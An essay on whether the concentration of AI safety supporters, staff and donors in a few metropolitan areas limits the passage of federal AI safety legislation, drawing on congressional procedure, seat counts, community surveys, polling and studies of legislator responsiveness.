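# Why geographically broad constituencies matter for passing AI safety legislation

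## How does Congress pass a law, and where does geography come in?

Voters elect members of the United States Congress by geographic area. Each of 435 districts elects one member of the House of Representatives, and each of the 50 states elects two senators. A group whose ten thousand supporters all live in one city can press the few members who represent that city, but it has no voters in the other members' districts or states.

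AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as mass-casualty misuse or the loss of human control over a system. AI safety legislation has the same aim. It might require developers to test their models, report incidents or allow audits, or it might let an agency block a model. The people and organizations behind these laws appear to cluster in a few professions and a few metropolitan areas, chiefly around San Francisco and Washington, DC. If so, they face an old question in American politics about how far a cause can get in Congress when its supporters live close together.

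### The steps a bill must survive

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes how a bill moves through Congress. Only a member can introduce a bill, which then goes to the committee that handles its subject. Each committee receives far more bills than it can take up, so the chair, who always belongs to the majority party, picks which ones get a hearing or a markup. In a markup, committee members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. A chair who opposes a bill can block it by leaving it off the agenda.

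In the House, majority party leaders decide which surviving bills reach the floor. The House considers most of them under "suspension of the rules", a procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. Other bills need a special rule from the Rules Committee, where the majority party outnumbers the minority nine to four. The committee generally does what the majority's leaders want. A bill with a special rule then needs a simple majority to pass, or 218 votes if all 435 members vote.

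Individual members have more control in the Senate than in the House, and leaders have less. A senator can place a "hold" on a bill by telling the majority leader that they would object to taking it up, and the leader must then use days of floor time to get around the objection. Senators can also filibuster, which means prolonging debate, or threatening to, to prevent a final vote. To end debate through a process called cloture, sixteen senators must sign a motion, and three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 members, must vote for it two session days later. The bill itself then needs only a simple majority. In practice, 41 senators can stop most legislation, and today they can do so by objecting, without having to hold the floor and talk, as Mesa (2026) explains in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*.

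One exception is budget reconciliation, which lets tax and spending bills pass with 51 votes under strict limits on their content. A requirement to test AI models would fit poorly within those limits. The majority could also abolish the filibuster, because 51 senators can set a new precedent. The Democratic caucus will hold 56 seats when the next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, so its leaders could lose five votes and still have 51. At least four of its members already publicly oppose abolishing the filibuster outright, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026). Mesa also describes a smaller package of changes from Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, that would let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority. This would matter a good deal for AI bills with sponsors from both parties, but the package needs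 67 votes.

Both chambers must pass identical text before a bill goes to the president, who then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Because it rarely does, the Congressional Research Service notes, Congress usually has to accommodate the president's position while writing the bill. Donald Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, holds the veto until January 2029.

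Some of these steps depend on one member of Congress, who answers to voters in a particular state or district. In September 2026, Mike Johnson of Louisiana controlled the House floor as Speaker, John Thune of South Dakota led the Senate majority, and Ted Cruz of Texas chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. None of them answered to voters in San Francisco or the Washington suburbs. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves, while Thune and Cruz were working on a bill of their own.

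Control over which bills advance changes hands in January. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer of New York as their leader on December 1, and Zoe Lofgren of California is seeking the chair of the House Science Committee. Control is moving toward the states where the AI safety community is concentrated, which is a reason to doubt that geography always works against the cause. But Schumer's caucus now includes new senators from Kansas, Texas and Alaska, and he needs their votes too.

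### Counting districts and counting states

Six states contain or border the places where AI safety work seems to cluster. The U.S. Census Bureau's apportionment after the 2020 census gives them 116 House seats: 52 for California, 26 for New York, 11 for Virginia, 10 for Washington, 9 for Massachusetts and 8 for Maryland. If every one of those members, Republican or Democrat, backed a bill, it would still be 102 votes short of a House majority. With all of the six states' senators, it would have 12 of the 60 votes it needs for cloture in the Senate. Washington, D.C., would add no votes, because it has no senators and its delegate cannot vote on the House floor.

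The example overstates support for the cause, because an AI researcher in Berkeley is a constituent of only one of California's 52 representatives. Even so, the table shows that the bloc falls far short at every stage. The table is based on every member voting, and it compares the six states with the Democratic caucus of the incoming Congress, which has 56 senators and an estimated 259 representatives. The House figure is an NBC News estimate cited in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* (Stevenson, 2026).

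| Vote | Needed | All members from the six states | Incoming Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, ordinary passage | 218 | 116 | 259 |
| House, suspension of the rules | 290 | 116 | 259 |
| Senate, cloture | 60 | 12 | 56 |
| Senate, final passage | 51 | 12 | 56 |
| Veto override, House | 290 | 116 | 259 |
| Veto override, Senate | 67 | 12 | 56 |

The six states could not block a bill either. Defeating a bill under suspension of the rules takes 146 representatives, and sustaining a filibuster takes 41 senators. Advocates who want to stop a federal law that weakens state AI rules therefore face much the same problem as advocates who want to pass an AI safety law.

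A united Democratic Party has far more votes than the six states, but it still needs four Republican senators for cloture. It needs 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

House seats are divided among the states by population, while every state gets two senators. House districts averaged 761,169 people at the 2020 census, varying somewhat because each state gets a whole number of seats. According to population estimates for July 2025, the six states have about 89.7 million residents, or 26 percent of the country, and fill 27 percent of the House but 12 percent of the Senate. The thirty smallest states have about 82.2 million people, or 24 percent of the country. They elect 108 representatives, slightly fewer than the six states, and 60 senators, five times as many. The smallest 21 states, from Wyoming up to Utah, have fewer people combined than California,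 and their 42 senators would be enough to sustain a filibuster.

Each state has two senators regardless of its population, an imbalance political scientists call malapportionment. *Sizing Up the Senate* (Lee and Oppenheimer, 1999), the standard work on its effects, describes the Senate as the most malapportioned legislature in the democratic world. California then had 32 million people and Wyoming had 480,000, a ratio of 67 to 1, which is unchanged today. The book finds that a state's population affects how senators relate to constituents, raise money and bargain in the chamber, and what policy results. For example, less populous states consistently receive a larger share of federal money than their share of the population.

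*Senate Countermajoritarianism* (Evans 2024) measures how often the small-state advantage changes who wins a Senate vote. It covers every roll call from 1789 to 2022 and credits each senator with half their state's population. On just under 12 percent of roll calls, the larger group of senators represented fewer people than the smaller one. The share varied widely, from 2 percent in 2013–14, under a Democratic majority, to nearly 40 percent in 2017–18, under a Republican one. Small states do not vote as a bloc, and Evans points out that Rhode Island and Delaware are neither rural nor conservative. He also cautions that national party loyalties now matter more than differences between states, and that bills that get through every stage often pass by wide margins. For AI safety, then, the small-state advantage should matter most on close party-line votes and very little for a bill with broad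 support in both parties.

### Supporters, lobbying and salience

Seat counts leave open why a senator from Kansas would vote for an AI bill at all. Several terms help with that question.

A legislator's constituency is the people he or she represents, though the word can also mean the group that supports a cause. Organized supporters are people who belong to a group and will act for its cause. They include a woman in Omaha who has joined a local chapter and will phone her representative before a vote, but not a neighbor who has only told a pollster that AI worries him. Geographic concentration is the degree to which a cause's organized supporters live in only a few districts or states.

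Grassroots lobbying means influencing legislators through ordinary constituents who call, write, visit or turn out. For example, before the Democratic leadership election on December 1, supporters of Chris Van Hollen, Schumer's challenger, made thousands of calls to senators' offices, but Van Hollen lost. Senators voted by secret ballot, so callers couldn't check how a senator had voted, as they could with a recorded vote on a bill.

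Elite lobbying is influence through experts, professional lobbyists, donors and personal access. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026), a post from the AI safety community of the San Francisco Bay Area, describes a small-scale example in which an employee of an AI lab takes a memo of at most three pages to the congressional staffer who handles technology. Geography matters even in these meetings. The post advises visitors to mention that they live in the member's district, because staffers put their own constituents first.

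Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A voter may favor safety tests for AI models and still choose a candidate based on electricity prices. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) cites an October 2026 Reuters poll that found most US voters favor new government rules on AI. But the priority Schumer named in this area for 2027 was the effect of data centers on consumers' energy bills, and ethanelasky describes the AI safety bills as less salient than most other issues.

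Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years.

A pivotal member is a legislator whose vote decides whether a bill gets enough votes. In an evenly split Senate, that can be one person. With 56 Democrats, it is more likely to be the fourth Republican to vote for cloture, who may well come from a state where AI safety has few organized supporters.

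### The argument and its rivals

The claim that geographic concentration limits what legislation AI safety advocates can get passed depends on four premises. Any one of them could be false even if the others are true, and the practical lesson would depend on which one was false.

1. *Organized supporters of AI safety legislation live in few districts and states.* This is a claim about members of groups, not about researchers or poll respondents. It fails if the membership has already spread well beyond the places where the researchers work. Advocates would then have to look elsewhere for the cause of their difficulties.
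2. *Members of Congress attend mainly to their own constituents.* Political scientists call the degree to which legislators' actions follow what constituents want or say responsiveness. If members instead follow their party, their donors or the president, new supporters in Kansas would change little, and the effort of recruiting them would go to waste.
3. *A bill needs members from many places.* The arithmetic above makes this hard to deny for a bill that must pass on its own. It is weaker for a clause inside a larger one. Congress passes certain routine bills every year, and a few well-placed members can attach an AI provision to a bill that everyone else supports for other reasons.
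4. *Nothing else fills the gap.* Money, expertise, party leadership and public alarm are the candidates. If any of them can win over distant members, a broad base would be useful without being necessary.

A bill needs votes from many places, but it may not need organized supporters in many places. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Nathaniel Moran of Texas, both Republicans, already sponsor AI safety bills with Democratic partners, and seat counts don't explain why.

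People who think a broad base is necessary accept all four premises. They think a few sympathetic members from distant states can introduce bills, but the last dozen votes needed to pass them come from members who have no personal interest in the subject and will work on it only if their constituents ask.

Others think that insider work suffices. Low salience helps their case, since a member who hears nothing from voters about a bill is freer to take an expert's advice. ethanelasky argues that the final text of the AI bills is still open, that staffers sometimes write bills and amendments themselves, and that many of them want to learn about AI but do not know whom to trust, so a few hours of a specialist's time could make a large difference. The post's main example is that some proposals for government-licensed evaluators would admit only for-profit firms, or would bar groups that take money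 from funders with ties to AI labs. Such terms could exclude METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. A specialist might get a clause like that changed, but it is much less clear that the same person could win four Republican votes for cloture.

Another view is that party control or a shock decides whether a bill passes, and that the distribution of its supporters matters little. People who hold this view can point to Democrats' plans for 2027. According to AsiaOne, Democrats intend to introduce bills on independent testing and on liability, and to use their committees to question AI executives under oath. The historical evidence for this view is mixed. A Democratic majority made the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, possible. Stevenson recalls that the bill needed all 60 members of the Democratic coalition to get past a filibuster in December 2009. But Bill Clinton's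 health plan never reached a vote in the 1990s, although his party controlled both chambers.

The threshold may also be less of an obstacle than it looks. Sarah Binder, a political scientist who studies the filibuster, told Stevenson that a bill moderate enough to win four Republican senators might attract a dozen or more, because few senators are near the ideological center. A dozen would be more than the 11 Republicans that Democrats need to override a veto in the Senate, but they would still need 31 Republicans in the House.

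Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment firm Raymond James, thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Industry warnings about the most advanced models had not done so by mid-September 2026. They had members of both parties calling for guardrails, but Roll Call found no bill with a critical mass of support, and John Barrasso of Wyoming, the Senate majority whip, saw none heading for a vote. Congressional leaders were at best lukewarm about regulation. Any new warnings in 2027 will reach committee chairs who are friendlier to regulation, but the president will be the same.

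## Where are the people who want AI safety laws?

The first premise is that organized supporters of AI safety legislation live in few districts and states. No public register of these supporters exists to check this against. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) argued that nobody can define the community precisely, because people belong to it by sharing certain worries and "there are no card-carrying members (yet)". A few groups now have chapters and members, but the best location data still cover people connected to the cause, such as those who work in the field or belong to communities it recruits from, rather than the organized supporters themselves.

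### Staff and jobs

Few people work in AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time jobs in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work. The same author counted about 400 in 2022. Spread evenly across the 435 House districts, 1,100 people would come to two or three per district, and many of them live in Britain. The field has probably grown since the 2025 estimate, but even at ten times the size it would supply only about 25 people to a district of 761,000. Paid staff are too few to be a voting bloc anywhere. They matter to Congress for their expertise and for how many other people they can persuade to join them.

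*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, a post from within the community, lists San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington as home to most of the field's talent, with Boston and New York among the runners-up. This list is an insider's impression and isn't based on a count. The post says the pattern persists because the leading cities have shared offices for researchers and new organizations, and because many employers in the field require or strongly prefer that new staff move to a hub. Moving is easier for a student than for a mid-career engineer settled in Denver.

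If the engineer moves to Berkeley, Colorado loses a committed supporter to California, which hardly needs another. The post does not discuss this political side effect. It lists Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver and Atlanta as American cities with many technology workers and no AI safety hub. The last four are outside the six states whose votes the previous section counted. The author wants hubs in these cities to widen the pool of recruits and reduce groupthink, but concedes that the field may gain more from having its people close together.

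AI safety advocacy staff who live in the Washington area can easily attend congressional hearings, but only those in the Virginia and Maryland suburbs have voting members of Congress they can lobby as constituents.

### What the community surveys show

Better numbers exist for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many people came to AI safety through it, although many of its members put global poverty or animal welfare first. *EA Survey 2024* (Elsey and Moss) reports that about 34 percent of its respondents live in the United States. The table compares the share of these American respondents living in each of three hubs, calculated from the survey's worldwide figures, with each metropolitan area's approximate share of the US population.

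| Area | Share of all respondents | Share of US respondents | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 5.7% | 17% | 2% |
| Washington, DC | 3.8% | 11% | 2% |
| New York City | 3.3% | 10% | 6% |
| Rest of the United States | 21.6% | 63% | 90% |

The Bay Area has about seven times as many respondents as expected from its population, and Washington, D.C. has about six times as many. New York has less than twice as many. The movement is therefore geographically concentrated, but nearly two-thirds of its American respondents live outside these three areas, some of them in smaller hubs such as Seattle and Chicago. A movement distributed this way would have at least a few people in many districts.

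The pattern also seems stable. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 39 percent of respondents lived in the United States and 6.3 percent in the Bay Area, so the Bay Area had about 16 percent of American respondents, almost the same share as in 2024. New York's share fell from about 13 percent to 10 percent. Washington's share of all respondents has been rising since the early surveys, which Elsey and Moss tentatively link to policy work. They warn against reading much into such changes, because an enthusiastic local organizer can raise a city's response rate.

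Supporters who live near each other are not necessarily organized. Only 22 percent of American respondents belonged to a local effective altruism group, compared with 40 to 80 percent in many other countries. The Bay Area had many respondents but few group members. Elsey and Moss suggest that people in older communities may stay involved without attending a group. In Washington, 51 percent of respondents put themselves in the top category of engagement, compared with 24 percent nationally. The most committed Americans in the movement are therefore even more concentrated than the table shows. Local groups mostly meet for discussion, and joining one does not commit a member to calling a senator.

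Profession, education and party narrow the base further. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares the American public with readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular in the rationalist community, which overlaps heavily with AI safety. In early 2025, 51 percent of the blog's readers had a graduate or professional degree, compared with 14 percent of the public. About 88 percent were men. About 65 percent leaned toward the Democrats and 10 percent toward the Republicans. Among the public, 28 percent leaned toward the Democrats and 26 percent toward the Republicans, and most of the rest were independent. Only 4 percent of the readers were retired, compared with 24 percent of the public. Retired people vote at high rates and have time to call a legislator's office on a weekday.

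The author did the analysis quickly with AI-written code and tells readers to be suspicious of it. The blog also has readers abroad, so the comparison with Americans is loose. Even so, an error large enough to erase a gap of 51 to 14 seems unlikely. A Republican senator who wants to hear about AI risk from Republican voters at home would find few in this community.

Frazier points out that AI safety draws on computer scientists, law professors, philosophers, journalists and biologists in many countries, and thinks this breadth protects the community from being dismissed as insular. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks only one discipline is concerned about AI safety, but it helps less in Congress, because nearly all of these professions require a university education and are found mostly in large cities and college towns.

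### Chapters and members

Groups that ask their members to lobby come closest to having organized supporters in the sense used here. One is PauseAI US, which wants an international treaty against building smarter-than-human AI until people know how to make it safe. It also campaigns for federal and state safeguards. According to *Local Group Leader*, an advertisement for volunteers online in March 2026, the organization was active in 20 US cities. Local leaders recruit volunteers, run campaigns to lobby elected officials, collect petition signatures and get to know local media. They are unpaid, and PauseAI US asks them for five to ten hours a week.

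Local groups in 20 cities could have 40 senators among them if each city is in a different state, but far fewer if several are in California. Their size matters too, since five volunteers in Omaha may get a meeting with their representative's staff but are too few to keep a phone line busy. The same questions about location and size apply to Encode, an advocacy group that students founded in 2020. Independent counts of either organization's active members by state or district are hard to find, and without them nobody can say how widely organized support has spread.

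Protest turnout gives a rough idea of scale. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a march in San Francisco on March 21, 2026, that drew about 200 people and was then the largest AI safety protest in US history. Earlier ones had drawn about 25. By comparison, hundreds came to a single planning meeting about a data center in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents.

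The march's head organizer, Michaël Trazzi, told Understanding AI that he had not tried to get the largest possible crowd. He wanted to reach employees of the AI company Anthropic and chose a demand that he thought some of them could support, so turnout is a poor measure of how many sympathizers the cause could gather. His choice of audience also shows how the location of the AI companies draws activism to San Francisco, though a protest meant to persuade a committee chair from Texas would be better held in Texas.

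The fullest recent survey of these organizations is *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), a roundup published on November 25. Most of the organizations in it wrote their own summaries, and Gates states that nobody independently verified the claims. The roundup is useful as evidence that a range of grassroots groups exists and of what they say they do. The groups' own membership figures need more caution, since the groups are asking readers for money and volunteers.

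Gates, who once founded a grassroots group called Humans in Control, argues that such groups have received very little money compared with the rest of the field. The claim covers both 501(c)(3) charities, which may do only limited lobbying, and 501(c)(4) organizations, which may lobby without limit but whose donors get no tax deduction. Gates thinks the shortage of money has made some groups too cautious to take opportunities they otherwise would. A former organizer has an obvious reason to see the sector as underfunded. But if Gates is right, organized supporters are thinly spread partly because of what donors have chosen to fund, so the thin spread is weaker evidence about whether people in Ohio or Kansas would join if asked.

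### Who pays

AI safety draws its money from an even smaller circle than its staff. Around the start of 2025, Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that more than half of the field's philanthropic funding came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, which gives through Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy). Todd noted that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks. When one donor supplies most of a field's money, a decision like that can cut off much of the field's contact with one party.

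The group of donors has grown since then, but mostly within the same industry. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI companies as funders alongside Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian who helped build Skype. Chen worries that they would all lose money together if AI company valuations collapsed. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) made a similar point in September, when the next wave of grants depended on two AI companies' stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public, so much of the coming money will belong to current and former employees of San Francisco companies.

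Donors, though, can fund candidates in places where they cannot vote. In March 2026, for example, a super PAC led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson backed Valerie Foushee in a close House primary in North Carolina. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) By October, according to International Business Times' *AI Safety Advocates Are Spending Tens of Millions* (2026), researchers, tech workers and other individuals were funding candidates of both parties who supported stronger safeguards. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that safety PACs had become a major source of election funding, while their best-known opponent, an industry-backed super PAC that had started with more than $100 million, had raised no new money that quarter.

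### What the rest of the public thinks

Support in polls does not follow this pattern. *AI is primarily a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) cites a May 2026 University of Pennsylvania survey in which 65 percent of Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 53 percent of Republicans, 73 percent of independents, and about the same share of Democrats. The October Reuters poll mentioned earlier also found that most voters favored new rules.

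More Americans also view AI negatively than positively. In an NBC News survey that Understanding AI cites, 46 percent had a negative impression of it and 26 percent a positive one. Neither party has gained an advantage from this. In NBC's March poll, 20 percent thought Republicans would do a better job of governing AI and 19 percent thought Democrats would.

These poll answers cover much more than AI safety legislation. Someone who wants more regulation may be thinking of chatbots that talk to children, job losses or a rising electricity bill, and may have no opinion on whether an agency should be able to block the release of a dangerous model. The polls show that voters in both parties would accept some kind of regulation, but not how many would favor a specific testing law after hearing the arguments against it.

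### From a national poll to a single district

A member of Congress cares about opinion in one state or district, and an ordinary national poll provides little information about it. A national sample of 1,000 people includes about nine Kansans, which gives a margin of error of more than 30 points for Kansas. It includes two or three people from an average House district.

Pollsters can survey each district separately, but that is expensive. The usual alternative is multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which estimates local opinion from a national sample in four steps.

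1. Pollsters ask several thousand people across the country the same question. They record each person's answer along with age, sex, race, education and district.
2. They fit a statistical model that predicts the answer from those traits and from where the person lives. This is the multilevel regression. If the sample has three people from a Nebraska district and all three favor regulation, the model does not put support there at 100 percent. It starts from what it would expect in a district with that income, region and voting history, and moves the estimate up slightly.
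3. They use census data to count how many people of each type live in each district, for example white women aged 45 to 64 without a college degree.
4. They multiply each type's predicted support by that type's share of the district's population and add up the results. This is the poststratification.

Suppose education is the only trait that matters, and the model predicts 60 percent support among people without a degree and 70 percent among people with one. In a district where 70 percent of adults have no degree, estimated support is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 70, or 63 percent. In a district divided evenly between the two groups, it is 65 percent.

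The method works well when opinion follows traits that the census measures, but less well when a place is unusual for some other reason, such as a large data center or a laboratory that employs half the town. In those places, the model pulls the estimate toward those of districts with similar census traits. It can therefore make opinion look more uniform across the country than it is.

Researchers at Yale publish district estimates of this kind for opinion on climate change. Comparable estimates for AI regulation are hard to find, but the Pennsylvania figures allow a crude one based only on party. In a district where 60 percent of adults are Republicans, 25 percent independents and 15 percent Democrats, the estimated share who think the government is doing too little would be 0.6 × 53 + 0.4 × 73, or 61 percent, assuming Democrats match independents at 73 percent. With these figures, the estimate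 would be at least 53 percent for any mix of the three groups, since a majority of each said the government was doing too little and the Republican share, 53 percent, is the lowest used here.

This estimate assumes that Republicans in rural Kansas think like Republicans everywhere else, which may be wrong. Because 53 percent is so close to half, support in the most conservative districts could well fall below a majority. But even a sizable error would leave most districts with a majority in favor of more regulation. Support for regulation is not geographically concentrated the way researchers and donors are.

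### How much people care

Polls on regulation do not measure salience, meaning how important people consider an issue compared with others. Pollsters usually measure salience by asking people either to name the most important problem facing the country or to choose from a list. A new issue does worse on the open question because respondents have to think of it themselves. A statement that some percentage of voters call AI a top issue means little without the question's wording.

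Several sources suggest that the salience of AI risk is rising from a low level. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, wrote on November 25 that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them". He thinks AI risk would have to be among the country's top two or three priorities before Washington would go as far as he wants, and that it isn't yet one of them. He also says attitudes are shifting rapidly and expects further AI incidents to cause sudden jumps in concern.

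Wiblin works for 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to take up careers in AI safety, and he was writing to recruit volunteers. He had little reason to play down public interest, though he may have wanted to persuade readers that the cause still needed them. He wrote more than two months after warnings from within the AI industry led members of both parties to call for guardrails, so his account suggests that the autumn's news did not make AI risk a leading issue. Firm figures on public interest before and after September 2026 are scarce, so the size of the change is uncertain.

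Candidates' behavior is another clue, because campaigns talk about what they expect voters to respond to. Bove reports that Democrats in the 2026 midterms talked about AI mainly in terms of electricity prices and data centers, though some platforms also covered online safety and taxes on AI profits. James Talarico, the party's Senate candidate in Texas, called for stricter rules on data centers' environmental impact. These issues are closer to daily life than the loss of human control over AI, and a legislator can satisfy voters on any of them without requiring safety tests.

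The public and the AI safety community also worry about different things. In the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running national study, 28 percent of respondents were extremely worried and 40 percent somewhat worried that AI would take over many human jobs. Among Astral Codex Ten readers asked about existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival), 17 percent were extremely worried and 26 percent somewhat worried. As *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* points out, the questions are too different to show that the public is more alarmed. The answers do suggest that most people's concern starts with jobs.

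### Where the exposed jobs are

If jobs are the most common worry, new supporters might come from the places where AI could do the most work. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, mapped these places in June 2026. Bove explains that Brookings rated a county as more exposed if a larger share of its workforce held roles that AI could handle. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024.

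That tilt is stronger than it may seem, because Democrats carried fewer than one in five US counties that year. Brookings attributes it to "occupational sorting". Office work makes up more of the economy in large cities, which mostly vote Democratic, and companies are trying out AI on office work first. The exposed places include Manhattan, the Bay Area and Seattle's King County. Seattle has no AI safety hub, but the Bay Area is the field's main American center and New York is a smaller one. A campaign built on fear of losing office jobs could therefore recruit partly in the same places where the researchers live.

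The map has exceptions that matter for counting votes. Thirty-eight of the 100 counties voted Republican, and Bove names Arizona and Georgia as swing states with high exposure. Exposure describes people's jobs, which may not predict their opinions. A paralegal in Atlanta whose work AI can do may feel threatened by it, enjoy using it or never have thought about it. The Pennsylvania survey found that most Republicans supported more regulation. Many Republicans live in counties with low exposure, so people evidently have reasons other than exposure for wanting regulation.

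### What is concentrated and what is not

The first premise is well supported for expertise and money. Every source on where the field's staff live points to the same few cities, although none is a full census, and the main donors made their fortunes in one industry. For members of campaigning groups, the premise is plausible but unproven. PauseAI US had reached 20 cities by early 2026, and most American effective altruists live outside the three main hubs, so a wider organization could draw on people who are already there. People in both parties widely agree that government should do more about AI.

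It is likely that most Kansans think the government does too little to regulate AI, but that very few would call their senators about a particular bill. PauseAI US, Encode and the groups in the Gates roundup could make this estimate much more certain by publishing their active member counts for each congressional district.

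## Do members of Congress respond to their constituents?

The argument's second premise is that members of Congress attend mainly to their own constituents, so a group with members in Utah has influence over Utah's senators that a group in Berkeley lacks. Political scientists began testing this premise in the 1950s by comparing legislators' votes with opinion in their districts. More recently, they have run experiments that randomly select which legislators hear from constituents.

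### Comparing votes with district opinion

Later work still builds on *Constituency Influence in Congress* (Miller and Stokes, 1963). Just after the 1958 election, Miller and Stokes interviewed the sitting representative, any challenger and a sample of residents in each of 116 House districts. Most residents knew almost nothing about particular bills, so the interviews covered broad attitudes in three areas: social welfare (such as public housing and aid to education), foreign involvement (such as economic and military aid) and civil rights (such as school desegregation).

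Within each area, Miller and Stokes scored residents by how far they favored government action, averaged the scores in each district and ranked the districts. They ranked the representatives by their votes in the House, and again by the opinions they gave in confidential interviews. They also measured what each representative believed the district wanted. The table shows how closely district opinion matched each of these three measures. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

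| Policy area | Representative's votes | Representative's belief about the district | Representative's own opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Social welfare | about 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Foreign involvement | −0.09 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The negative figure for foreign involvement is not statistically different from zero. In all three areas, members' own opinions and their beliefs about the district together predicted their votes well, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9. But outside civil rights, the link between members and their districts was weak because members knew little about what their constituents thought.

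District opinion can influence a member's votes in two ways. Voters can elect someone who shares their views and votes by conviction, or a member can vote as the district wants for fear of losing the seat. On civil rights, fear of the voters explained more than twice as much of the variation in votes as members' own opinions did. The issue was so charged that members could hardly misread their districts, and voters punished those who departed from local opinion. Brooks Hays of Arkansas lost his seat in 1958 to a write-in candidate because voters thought him too moderate during the Little Rock school crisis. On social welfare, conviction mattered more. The parties had fought over it for a generation, so a voter who knew only a candidate's party could guess where he stood. On foreign policy, many members simply followed the administration's advice.

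AI safety bills in 2026 look more like foreign aid in 1958 than like civil rights. The bills are technical, most members have no reliable measure of what their voters think of them, and the president has a known position that members can follow. If the comparison holds, district opinion alone would have little influence on how members vote.

The study's main weakness is its small samples, which averaged about 17 residents per district (fewer than 2,000 across 116 districts). Noise in samples this small pulls correlations toward zero. Miller and Stokes found that the Democratic vote share in their samples closely matched the official returns (a correlation of 0.93), but they warned that districts differ more in party than in opinion, which makes party easier to measure. Page, Shapiro and colleagues (1984), in *Constituency, Party, and Representation in Congress*, used a 1978 survey that drew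 its sample district by district. They found a high degree of representation on social welfare, nearly as much on racial issues, and much less on abortion or law and order. Measurement error therefore probably explains some of the weak link on social welfare in 1958, but representation still varied by issue twenty years later.

Miller and Stokes also found that in contested districts, fewer than one in five residents had read or heard anything about both candidates, and only about 3 percent of the comments people made about candidates concerned legislation. Yet more than four-fifths of the members who had faced an opponent believed that their record and personal standing had strongly influenced the result. Part of the reason is that members know their districts through people who write letters and come to meetings, and these people are far better informed than their neighbors. Members also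 worry about their margins, and a vote that most people never hear of can still give an opponent something to use. Both tendencies can help a few dozen organized supporters influence a member.

Correlations cannot show who influences whom. Members often share their neighbors' values because they come from the same place, and sometimes constituents adopt the member's views. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a research guide from an education advocacy group, describes an experiment by David Broockman and Daniel Butler in which state senators wrote to randomly chosen constituents stating their positions on issues such as marijuana. Surveys of 1,047 constituents before and after the letters showed that people moved toward the senator's view, whether or not the letter gave reasons at length.

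### Experiments on state legislators

Random assignment solves this problem. If a coin toss decides which legislators receive a message, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a large enough difference in their votes is probably due to the message.

Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, ran an experiment with the New Mexico legislature. In the summer of 2008, the governor called a special session on a set of spending proposals. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Legislators who got the results were much more likely to vote in line with local opinion than those who did not. Butler and Nickerson conclude that legislators want to be more responsive than they are but lack the information about local opinion.

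New Mexico has only 112 legislators, so any estimate from one vote there is imprecise. Alexander Coppock, a political scientist at Yale, reanalyzed the data in 2014 and reported that the information had also spread to like-minded colleagues, nearly doubling its total effect. He withdrew that claim in *Information Spillovers* (2017) after other researchers found a coding error. His corrected best estimate is that receiving the results made a legislator 25 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 62.5 points less likely to 17.5 points more likely. This estimate averages across districts that liked the bill and districts that did not, so it does not contradict the finding that votes moved toward local opinion.

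Most campaigns can't survey 10,690 people, but they can organize emails and phone calls. Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. The coalition's software steered supporters' emails toward randomly chosen legislators and away from the rest. According to 50CAN, the experiment included 120 of the state's 424 legislators. In Bergan's 2009 paper, the emails raised support on two pivotal votes by about 20 percentage points. *Writing Your Representatives*, a review from the effective altruism community, reports that the targeted legislators received only about three emails each.

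The effect is surprisingly large for three emails, but the estimate is imprecise. With two groups of 60 and support near one half, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 18 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from roughly 2 to 38 points.

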